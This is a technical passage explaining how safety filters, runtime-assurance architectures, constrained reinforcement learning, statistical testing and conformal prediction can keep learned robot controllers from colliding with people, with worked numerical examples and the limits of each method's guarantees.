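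Suppose a robot and a person are on a straight line, 1.0 m apart, with a margin of 0.3 m and a gain of 2 per second. Then h is 0.7 m and may fall no faster than 1.4 m/s. The distance shrinks at the robot's approach speed v_r plus the person's, v_h, so v_r ≤ 1.4 − v_h. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1.4 m/s, so the filter would cut a proposed 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s and leave a proposed 1 m/s unchanged. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, v_r can be at most −0.2 m/s, so the robot must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster.

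As the person keeps coming, h shrinks and the required retreat speed approaches the person's own, 1.6 m/s. A wheeled robot in an open hall might manage that for a while, but one with its back to a wall can't, and neither can an arm that is already fully folded. No command then satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds. If the robot stops at 1.0 m instead of retreating, the person crosses the margin 0.44 seconds later. Ames and colleagues state that their quadratic program assumes unlimited commands.

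The choice of gain also assumes that the robot can brake hard enough. With a gain of 5, the robot may approach a stationary person at 3.5 m/s from the same distance, but it must then slow down at γ²h, or 17.5 m/s², compared with 2.8 m/s² for a gain of 2. The inequality does not account for whether the motors can do this, because the example assumes that the robot can change its speed at will. Bouvier and colleagues describe the problem using relative degree, the number of times one has to differentiate a limit before the command appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the command sets the velocity and 2 if it sets the acceleration, and a higher degree requires more anticipation. For relative degree 2, Ames and colleagues use a condition on the second derivative, ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ, which is valid only if the robot is not already approaching the edge too fast when the filter starts.

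They also give a way to respect the motors' limits. The designer picks a manoeuvre that the robot can certainly perform, such as hard braking, and defines h as the smallest clearance during that manoeuvre. Vats and colleagues constructed their certificate in the same way, but used the task's own flow instead of a braking manoeuvre. While h is positive, the manoeuvre satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has a solution.

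Small errors do not ruin the guarantee, because the inequality also applies outside the safe set. If noise puts the robot 0.2 m from a person who stands still, h is −0.1 m and the filter makes the robot retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster. A persistent error, however, can keep the robot too close. If the filter assumes a person is standing still when they are walking in at 0.4 m/s, the distance can settle at 0.1 m instead of 0.3 m, and above 0.6 m/s the person reaches the robot. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives the general result that only a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. A designer who can bound the error can enlarge the margin to compensate. Here, a margin of 0.5 m would keep the distance at 0.3 m for an error of 0.4 m/s.

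### Stopping before anyone can arrive

An arm bolted to a bench can't move away from an approaching person, but it can stop before they reach it. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) prove that their robot stops completely before a person can touch it. Their method applies speed and separation monitoring to a learned policy. The proof does not rule out contact, because a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

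Their policy selects a new target posture about five times a second, and a conventional planner turns it into an intended trajectory. The safety layer, which they call a shield, runs about 250 times a second. While the robot executes one step, the shield prepares the next:

1. It takes one further step of the intended trajectory and appends a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop.
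2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through until it stopped, and the space that any part of the person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap at any moment before the arm is at rest, the robot executes the step.
4. If they overlap, the robot executes the fail-safe manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. It then takes a step only if a verified stop will be available afterwards, so it always has one available. Each verified stop ends with the robot at rest, so the guarantee has no time limit, even though each check covers only the time up to the next stop.

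That short look ahead lets the arm work close to someone. Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s. If the arm needs 100 ms to stop and each step lasts 4 ms, a person can cover only 21 cm in that time. To keep the calculation fast, the shield encloses the arm's links and the person's limbs in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and tests the capsules for overlap.

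The 2022 proof also assumes that a sensor system, such as motion capture, measures every joint of the person's body within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the proof to robots with bounded disturbances, measurement errors and delays. They say that this lets the guarantee carry over from simulation to the real world. The guarantee carries over only if the real disturbances, delays and human speeds stay within the bounds used in the calculation. A hand that reaches out at 3 m/s to catch a falling part covers 31 cm in the same 104 ms, so it can reach the arm while the arm is still braking.

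### Braking along the planned path

The fail-safe manoeuvre of Thumm and Althoff keeps the arm on its intended path and changes only the timing. Write the path as q(s), the joint angles as a function of a path parameter s. The joint velocities are then

q̇ = q′(s) ṡ

At normal speed, ṡ is 1. To brake, the controller reduces ṡ to 0, and every joint slows down in the same proportion. The arm passes through the same postures as it would at normal speed, only later, and stops in one of them.

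If each joint instead braked as hard as it could, the shoulder might stop before the elbow. A hand moving in a straight line 2 cm above a table would then swing off that line and could hit the table. Braking along the path avoids this, so an earlier check of the path against the table and other fixed objects stays valid. The robot can also resume from where it stopped, much as a dynamic movement primitive could after phase stopping. Stopping takes longer, however, because the other joints must brake more slowly to match the one that needs the most time. To shorten the stop, Thumm and Althoff plan normal motion with gentle limits on acceleration and jerk, and let the fail-safe manoeuvre use the full limits that the manufacturer permits.

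Swerving can keep the robot moving and preserve a distance that braking would lose, as the retreat did in the one-dimensional example. But it takes the arm into unchecked space, so the layer would have to test the new path against the table, the arm's own links and any other people. The swerve would also have to end in a verified stop. Thumm and Althoff therefore leave detours to the policy, which can learn to move around a person, while the shield only brakes.

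### Searching for a safe plan

A predictive safety filter does not rely on one fixed manoeuvre. At each step it searches for a whole sequence of commands u_0, …, u_{T−1} that ends safely and starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal:

minimise |u_0 − u_p|² subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), every limit at every step, and x_T ∈ S_f

The terminal set S_f contains states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the policy's action can begin a safe plan that ends in S_f, the filter leaves the action unchanged. The robot executes only the plan's first command, and the filter then searches for a new plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also covers a failed search, after which the robot follows the rest of its last plan until it reaches S_f. The proof uses the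 same induction as the proof for the shield. Schoellig and colleagues describe a close relative of that shield as a simulation-based version of the predictive filter with a fixed backup.

The search lets the filter accept more actions than a fixed manoeuvre would, because the plan can include swerves and partial braking. However, the length of the plan limits the robot's speed. A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² and plans 0.5 seconds ahead cannot stop within the plan from any speed above 1.0 m/s, so the filter has to reject higher speeds even in an empty hall. A longer plan raises this limit but takes more computation. For an arm, whose equations are nonlinear, the search is a nonconvex problem, and a solver may miss a plan that exists or fail to finish before the next step.

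The plan also depends on the accuracy of the model f. If the robot ends up in a slightly different state from the one predicted, there may be no safe plan from there. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often make hard constraints infeasible in practical systems. One remedy is to tighten the limits in advance by an allowance for the error. Another, from *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), is a recovery mechanism that steers the robot back to states in which the hard problem has a solution. It adds slack variables, which let a plan exceed its limits in return for a penalty. Schoellig and colleagues add that, for convex problems, a sufficiently large linear penalty ensures that the plan exceeds its limits only when the hard problem has no solution.

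### Handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers rather than correcting individual commands. It has a high-performance controller (which can be a learned policy), a simpler high-assurance controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that avoids collisions with the ground. Its backup controller can perform only one predefined manoeuvre, which is to roll and pull up.

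The backup does not have to be able to do the task, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A robot may need a huge network to fold laundry, but a short program that engineers can fully analyse is enough to hold its arms still.

The decision module must hand control to the backup while the backup can still recover. The backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the robot to its target. Engineers usually can't calculate this region exactly, so they certify a smaller one. Suppose the backup of a wheeled robot could recover from 50 cm off its route, but engineers can only prove it for 20 cm. The decision module then switches to the backup at 20 cm, even if the learned controller was steering around a bag on the floor. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions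 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these early handovers by using several trusted controllers that the robot can switch between safely, and a certified region that depends on the situation. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when the high-performance controller was a network that had learned by imitation.

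Some engineers want a proof for the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, while others avoid the proof for the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The safety guarantee then depends on the check and the model it uses being correct.

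### Leaving only safe actions to choose from

ATACOM, short for acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold, does not correct the policy's actions afterwards. It redefines what an action means, so that in principle every action respects the limits. Suppose that a robot's position q must not exceed 1 m. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ and requires

q + ½μ² = 1

Since ½μ² is never negative, q can't exceed 1 on this curve. The policy outputs only a number α, which sets how fast the robot moves along the curve, giving a velocity of q̇ = μα. At q = 0.5 m, μ is 1, and at q = 0.98 m it is 0.2, so the same α moves the robot at a fifth of the speed. At the limit, μ and the velocity are both zero. With many joints and limits, the curve becomes a surface, and the policy outputs a direction within it.

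This works perfectly only in continuous time. A digital controller holds each velocity for a short interval, so the robot moves in small straight steps along the tangent and drifts off the curve. In the example, with α = 1, a robot that starts at 0.5 m overshoots the limit by 1 cm at 50 steps a second and by 1 mm at 500. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back, but its developers write in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that, because of discretisation, they can make the violation arbitrarily small but not zero. They also say that ATACOM ensures safety at each step but not in the long term, so a robot can avoid every immediate danger and still end up in a position where it has no safe move left.

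The original method required limits that depend only on what the robot controls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended it to moving people, assuming the robot knows or can estimate their velocity. They also replaced the quadratic slack, because it makes the effect of α ambiguous for a policy that can't observe μ. In the example above, each position matches both a positive and a negative μ, and the same α moves the robot in opposite directions depending on the sign. The method enforces a limit on the distance to a person as estimated by a neural network that learned the shape of the human body, and the proof does not cover errors in that estimate.

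POLICEd RL, the method of Bouvier and colleagues, builds the limit into the network itself. To enter the unsafe region, the robot would have to cross a buffer along its edge. During training, the algorithm adjusts the network so that its output is affine (a linear function plus a constant) throughout the buffer. If the robot's dynamics are affine there too, its velocity towards the edge is largest at one of the buffer's corners. If that velocity is zero or negative at every corner, the robot can't cross the buffer. A box-shaped buffer in seven coordinates has 128 corners, which a computer can check quickly.

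The method needs no equations for the robot and adds no computation in use. For nonlinear robots, though, it relies on a numerical estimate of how far the dynamics depart from affine ones, which is measured from samples rather than proved. The guarantee also holds only if training succeeds in making the buffer repel the robot. It covers one flat boundary at relative degree 1, so it suits the edge of a workbench much better than a person, whose body is curved and moves.

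### Learned critics as guardrails

In some systems, the guardrail is a learned network. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, trained a safety critic in simulation to estimate the risk of a future collision as a number between 0 and 1. A conventional method refines the robot's motion for precision while the estimate is below 0.8. Above that, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over to avoid the obstacle.

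This resembles Simplex, but neither the critic nor the avoidance policy comes with a proof. In 50 simulated trials at each speed, the avoidance control hit an obstacle moving at 0.2 m/s in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 m/s, a quarter of walking speed, in 36%. The critic's score is also hard to interpret as a limit, because it is multiplied by a discount factor for every step until the impact. If that factor were 0.99 at the system's 50 steps a second, a certain collision would score above 0.8 only in the last 0.44 seconds before impact.

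A hard constraint can fail when its inputs are wrong. A safety critic can allow a collision even with correct inputs, because it enforces a threshold on its own estimate of risk, and nobody has bounded the difference between that estimate and the true risk. The critic may reduce collisions, but only tests can show whether it does.

The same applies to a barrier function that a network learns. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, let users teach one by moving their arms around a stationary robot to show which distances feel nearly dangerous. The network learns to give positive values to the safe examples and negative values to the nearly dangerous ones, and the filter looks for actions that satisfy the barrier condition. The usual theorem would apply if the learned function met the conditions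 everywhere, but training enforces them only on the examples. In one simulated driving task, dangerous cases still occurred at a rate of 3.3%. Bouvier and colleagues point to another difficulty with learned certificates: the better the robot behaves, the fewer violations there are to learn from.

### What the proofs assume

The table lists the conditions for each method with a proof.

| Method | The robot | People and sensing | If a condition fails |
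|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function filter | Known dynamics, and motors that can carry out every correction | Current distance and the person's velocity | The filter finds no command, or the robot settles inside the margin |
| Reachability shield | Bounded tracking error, and brakes that stop the arm as planned | A maximum human speed, and every body part located within a known error | A moving arm can hit someone, at full speed if the sensors missed them |
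| Predictive filter | An accurate model, and a solver that finishes in time | Limits that cover wherever the person may go | The robot follows an old plan or exceeds a limit |
| Simplex | A backup that recovers from every state in its certified region | A monitor that detects danger in time | The handover comes too late |
| ATACOM | Known dynamics and short time steps | The person's velocity and an accurate distance | The robot oversteps the limit, or people hem it in |
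| POLICEd RL | Deterministic dynamics that match those in training | One flat, stationary boundary | The buffer may no longer repel the robot |

Delay affects all of them. With the 305 ms delay of Bricher and Müller's fastest camera network, a filter in the one-dimensional example could register a distance of 0.3 m when the person had already reached the robot. The reachability shield can account for the delay, but at 2 m/s it then has to add 0.61 m to the space a person could occupy, nearly three times the 0.21 m for braking.

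A method can protect a person whom the sensors do not detect only if it treats every hidden space as occupied. Thumm and Althoff say that their shield also works with light curtains, which detect only that someone has crossed a line, but that the robot then moves more conservatively.

### Robots that stall

A filter can keep everyone safe and still prevent the robot from doing its job. A barrier function filter makes the smallest correction at each moment and doesn't plan a way past obstacles. If the policy aims straight through a person, the shape in the way determines whether the arm gets stuck. With a narrow, round shape, such as a forearm seen end-on, any slight sideways offset grows and the arm slips past. With a broad, flat shape, such as a person's back, the policy keeps pulling the arm to the point nearest the goal, and the arm stays there. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites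 a 2020 paper on these unwanted resting points and a 2025 paper that also covers endless loops and runaway paths. Jäger and colleagues mention chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth, as another drawback of safety filters.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup controller in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single alarm can end the task. They add reverse switching, which returns control to the learned controller. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switch back, the latter once the system is safe and stable again. The condition for switching back has to be stricter than the one for taking over, or the two controllers could alternate at the boundary.

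Thumm and colleagues try to reduce how often the reachability shield intervenes, because interventions can brake the robot abruptly and delay it while it recovers. Before the robot starts an action, the system checks the whole action followed by a stop, rather than only the first step followed by a stop. If the check fails, one method, proactive replacement, draws random alternatives until one passes. Another, proactive projection, moves the target to a nearby point that the robot can safely reach. If neither finds an action, the robot performs a neutral one, such as standing still. The original shield still runs underneath, so a poor substitute may slow the robot but doesn't make it less safe. The longer check is stricter because it has to allow for more movement by the person. At the rates given earlier, an action lasts 0.2 seconds, so a person could cover 60 cm before the robot has stopped,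 compared with 21 cm when only the first step is checked.

Defenders of filters can also reply that stalling is not a safety failure. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety (bad things do not happen) from liveness (good things eventually happen), and a barrier function guarantees only safety. This reply is fair when an arm waits in free space, even though failed tasks are a real drawback on physical robots. It is much less convincing when the arm has stopped with someone's hand pinned against the bench, or when a balancing robot can't safely stop at all. Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to avoid situations in which the filter acts. The obvious method is to penalize each intervention, but Thumm and colleagues found the penalty hard to set, because a weak one changed nothing and a slightly stronger one ruined the task.

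## What training for safety can and cannot promise

Choosing the size of a penalty is also the main difficulty in the simplest form of safe training, which may not use a filter. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unsafe. If r is the task reward, c the cost of unsafe behaviour and w a fixed weight, the policy learns to maximise the expected total of r − wc.

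Suppose a robot arm can move at any speed v up to 1 m/s, earns a reward of v per run because moving faster finishes more parts, and hits someone with probability 0.04v² per run. If training subtracts a penalty w for each collision, the expected reward is v − 0.04wv², which is highest at a speed of 12.5/w, or at top speed if w is below 12.5. A designer who accepts one collision in a hundred runs needs a penalty of 25, which gives 0.5 m/s. With a penalty of 12.5, the arm runs at top speed and hits people four times as often as the designer accepts. With a penalty of 50, it runs at 0.25 m/s, half the speed the designer's limit allows. In practice, designers don't know the collision formula beforehand, so they find the penalty by trial and error.

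### A budget instead of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer state the acceptable cost directly:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward of policy π over a run, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The usual solution adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable weight:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

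The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and then changes λ in proportion to J_C − d. The multiplier therefore rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. Suppose λ starts at zero in the example and changes by 100 times the excess cost in each round. At top speed the excess is 0.03, so λ grows by 3 a round, and the arm stays at top speed for five rounds. It then slows down as λ climbs towards 25, but it exceeds the budget in every round until then. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about such violations during training. Training should therefore begin in simulation, so that most of the early collisions happen there.

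Constrained policy optimisation tries to stay near the budget during training as well. Each update may change the policy only slightly, within a "trust region", and has to satisfy a linear estimate of the new cost:

J_C(π_old) + bᵀΔθ ≤ d

where Δθ is the change in the network's adjustable numbers and b estimates how the cost responds to it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the method, proves that one update can exceed the budget by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². In this bound δ is the size of the trust region, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and ε is the most that the new choice of actions changes the expected cost from any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 1,400ε. If ε is a hundredth of a collision, the theorem allows an excess of 14 collisions, which is no help to a designer with a budget of 0.01. The practical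 algorithm is also only an approximation of the one in the proof, whose steps would be too small to be useful.

### Learning from recordings

A robot can avoid dangerous trial and error by learning from recordings. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded runs, each with its rewards and costs, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. Nobody is at risk during training, but the new policy's cost remains an estimate until the robot runs it.

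Training on demonstrations by careful people doesn't require a cost function. But careful people rarely get into dangerous situations, so their recordings show little about how to get out of one. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, try to keep the robot in situations close to those demonstrated. They generate positions around the demonstrated paths, render what the camera would see from each, and keep those from which the goal is visible and the policy's vision network still recognises it. A recovery controller then holds the robot inside this region.

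The result is called an execution guarantee, which means that the policy achieves its best attainable success rate from anywhere in the region. This is weaker than the name suggests, because a policy whose best rate is 60% can meet the definition while failing in 40% of runs, and the definition does not mention people.

### An average and a single run

A policy with a low expected cost can still cause rare disasters. If a severe collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per run, a robot can severely injure someone in one run in a hundred and still meet the limit. The best policy within the limit may even choose between actions at random. If a fast route carries a 2% risk of a severe collision and a slow one carries none, the policy with the highest expected reward within the limit takes the fast route in half of its runs, chosen at random.

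A carefully chosen cost can at least give the budget a clear meaning. If every run with a collision has a cost of 1 and every other run has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. In a related construction, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds a record of the run so far to the state in order to require that the system stay safe for a whole run with a stated probability.

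However, training can't estimate very small probabilities well enough to enforce them. If the budget is one collision in a million runs and the policy collides ten times as often as that, a batch of 10,000 simulated runs has a 90% chance of containing no collisions. After such a batch, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

Discounting can hide even frequent collisions. With γ = 0.99 at 50 steps a second, a collision ten seconds into the run counts for 0.99^500, or 0.0066. A policy that hits somebody ten seconds into every run would therefore meet a discounted budget of 0.01. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that setting γ to 1 for the cost avoids this by making the budget undiscounted.

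Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address another kind of averaging. Suppose a robot has to pass through a crowded doorway in one run out of ten, and hits someone there in 10% of those runs. Its collision rate over all runs is 1%, but people in the doorway face a 10% risk each time it passes through. Gan and Mandal require the expected cost of the rest of the run (here, the chance of hitting someone) to stay within a limit after every history that can occur, so a limit of 1% in the doorway would rule this policy out.

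Under this rule, the best policy may need to remember earlier states. In one of their examples, a process starts in either of two states and then passes through the same third state, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. One starting state permits no later cost, and the other permits a cost of 1. A policy that depends only on the present state must give the same command in both cases, so it has to avoid the risky action and earns nothing. Letting the policy also use the time does not help, because both runs reach the third state at the same time. A policy that depends on the starting state can take the risky action only when that state permits the cost, and so earn the reward in half of the runs.

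Their limit is still an expectation, although it starts afresh at every step. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the stricter requirement that the worst moment of a run be safe with probability 1. It calls this requirement difficult to evaluate and possibly pessimistic, and replaces it with a limit on the expected worst cost, which is again an average over runs.

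### What training can add

Despite this, training has advantages over a formula, because many hazards depend on the situation in ways that nobody knows how to write down. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot spilling liquid from a jar, which is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. *Physical AI* mentions unsafe mixtures of chemicals and actions that only maintenance staff may perform. A barrier function has no obvious term for any of these, but a designer can include examples of them in the training. SafeVLA, for instance, trains a vision-language-action model under a cost budget, using scenes that contain a variety of risks.

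People can also mark danger without defining it. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), someone watches the robot repeat its task and stops it when, for example, a collision seems imminent. The algorithm learns a region of suspect states from the stopped runs.

A trained policy can also act before a filter would intervene. In the earlier example, a robot that stopped a metre from an approaching person had 0.44 seconds before the person crossed its safety margin. To move half a metre aside in that time, it would have to average 1.1 m/s. If it had learned to recognise two seconds earlier that the person was heading its way, 0.2 m/s would be enough. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that predicting people and planning around their reactions at the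 same time works better in practice than treating the two separately, but that such combined methods offer no safety guarantee.

Tasks that require touching people are perhaps the best argument for training. A robot with a filter that keeps it at a distance from people cannot help someone into a jacket. Power and force limiting allows contact, but its cap is the same whether the touch is useful or clumsy. A pull of 100 N on a sleeve is within the 150 N limit for the upper arm and could still hurt an injured shoulder. A policy can learn from demonstrations and penalties to pull gently and to let go when the person resists.

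Training can also help a robot that keeps stalling because its filter intervenes. *Physical AI* concludes that constrained learning leads a robot to propose fewer unsafe actions and reduces the need for intervention.

### Three million hours

Whether a policy has learned to be safe is a question for tests. Suppose that it fails dangerously with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

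p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Physical AI* gives exact upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies a learned policy only if the exact upper bound is below the failure rate the user can accept. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure.

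For a robot in continuous use, hours replace trials, and T hours without a dangerous failure put an upper bound of 3/T on the hourly rate of such failures. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours, which is similar to the rates used in the standards' performance levels, therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and a hundred robots would need 3.4 years. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) reported 2,545 hours of autonomous operation from four deployments of research robots. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, they show only that the rate is below about one per 850 hours.

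Automation makes repeated trials easier to run. *Physical AI* describes a test station that runs about 850 drawer-opening and similar episodes a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that rate, three million episodes would take almost ten years, and drawer-opening trials are a poor substitute for trials near people. Simulators can search for rare failures far more efficiently, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents the robot and its surroundings.

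Combining a learned policy with a filter greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose 3,000 failure-free hours show that the policy proposes a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 staged emergencies show that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below one per million hours, with roughly 90% confidence. But the policy and the filter often share a camera, and neither can detect a person the camera misses. *Physical AI* warns that a single stale measurement can undermine several safeguards at once.

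### When the count misleads

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from the conditions of real use. Robot trials often share a room, an operator and the same few volunteers. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study what happens if failures come in clusters. In their model x is the overall failure rate and λ, which here has nothing to do with the multiplier, is the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is

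(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

For a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of passing 3,000 independent trials is 5%. If the correlation between the outcomes of successive trials, λ, is 0.9, the chance rises to 74%. If λ is 1, the system either always works or always fails, so an unreliable system may be almost certain to pass any number of tests.

Salako and Zhao also find that a long perfect record can eventually reduce justified confidence. If an assessor starts with even a slight suspicion that the trials are correlated, and reasons as cautiously as the evidence allows, their confidence rises at first and then falls. This is because a long run of flawless trials makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. *Physical AI* similarly suggests that where sites differ a lot, testing at more of them may be more useful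 than repeating the training.

Selection causes a similar problem. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5%. Any one version has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%, and the team will want to release a version that passed.

Conditions also change after the test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record is worth in a new setting, using the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

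The calculation assumes that the car's software stays fixed and leaves software changes to future work. Retraining is harder to allow for, because training a network to grasp cups better may also change how it moves near a child. Unless there is independent reason to think the new version is no worse, the three million hours are evidence only about the old version.

Engineers in other fields put systems into service before testing them for the full number of hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that an aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more in service. The evidence has to support only the first six months of flights by a small fleet, and those flights then help to justify the next six months with a larger one. This seems a sensible way to introduce robots too. But the argument also relies on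 prior confidence that the software contains no faults, based on how engineers built and checked it. A learned policy provides much less basis for that confidence, and frequent retraining interrupts the accumulation of evidence.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a middle ground between a proof about every run and an average over many. It puts a region around a prediction, large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, and needs no model of how people move. Suppose a robot predicts people's paths and has 99 recordings to test its predictions against. The algorithm measures the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path in each recording, and takes the 90th smallest of these distances as its radius r. If the next person is like those in the recordings, their distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most r with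 a probability of at least 90%. A robot that stays r plus a safety margin away from the whole predicted path therefore keeps at least that margin from the person with the same probability.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information, so the new run could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. The guarantee is also an average over people, so if one visitor in ten is a child, a 90% radius can work for every adult and fail for every child. Higher probabilities require more data, as they do in testing. To guarantee that a person will stay within the radius in all but one run in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 recordings. With fewer, the radius is infinite.

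It also matters what the guarantee covers. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses conformal thresholds to warn that a learned policy is about to fail. Its guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs. The method also predicted 91% of failures, but the guarantee doesn't extend to that measured rate. For a person near the robot, the 9% it missed matter more than the false alarms.

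Exchangeability fails when people react to the robot. With a smaller radius, the robot drives closer to people, who then move differently from the people in the recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. They aimed for a radius that would contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs. A radius calibrated on runs without this reaction contained the path in almost none of the runs with it. The 90% guarantee therefore did not hold, although leaving the radius did not necessarily mean a collision, because this pedestrian moves away from the car.

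Their remedy adds an allowance each time the robot changes its plan. If q is the radius that fits the latest recordings, the next radius must satisfy

r_next ≥ q + β × (change in the robot's commands)

where β limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the commands. The commands in turn depend on the radius, and a number κ combines the two effects. When the current radius r is larger than necessary, the smallest safe choice is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2.0 m, q = 0.5 m and κ = 0.25, the robot reduces its radius to 0.8 m and collects new recordings before it goes further. In the simulation this kept the coverage at its target while the radius shrank.

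The guarantee depends on knowing β and on starting with a radius that is already safe. A person who freezes or jumps aside when the robot moves slightly faster has no useful β. The pedestrian study also used 1,000 runs for each update, which is easy in simulation and much harder with volunteers. The theory covers a robot that fixes its sequence of commands before each run and does not adjust them to what the person does.

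*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids the slow collection of new data. Whenever the robot revises its plan, the algorithm simulates how nearby people would respond and recalculates the radius from the simulated responses. Whether the radius fits real people depends on how accurately the simulation predicts their reactions.

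## Comparisons in simulation

In simulation, researchers can run an unprotected policy, a policy trained for safety and a filtered policy through the same scenes thousands of times without hurting anyone. This lets them rank the methods under equal conditions. They can also measure how many tasks each method leaves unfinished, which the safety proofs do not cover.

### Tests with a simulated person

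Thumm and Althoff tested their shield on a simulated six-joint arm at a workbench. The shield lets the arm move only while it has a verified way to stop. The simulated person replayed a single motion-capture recording of someone who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. The simulator varied the replay by shifting the person's position by up to 20 cm and the start time by up to a second. Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without, each for 6,000 episodes with random goal postures.

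The moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. The shielded policy's failures were mostly harmless. The person walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of episodes, and time ran out in about 25%, usually because the person was in the way.

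In a second task, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy hit them in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around them. The reward may explain part of this difference. The arm lost a point for each step until it reached its goal, and a collision ended the episode. Before discounting, an arm that hit the person after 10 steps lost 10 points, so it scored better than one that kept trying until the 100-step limit and lost 100. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions and a faster decision rate in the first task, but neither helped. They do not report how many times they repeated the training, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs.

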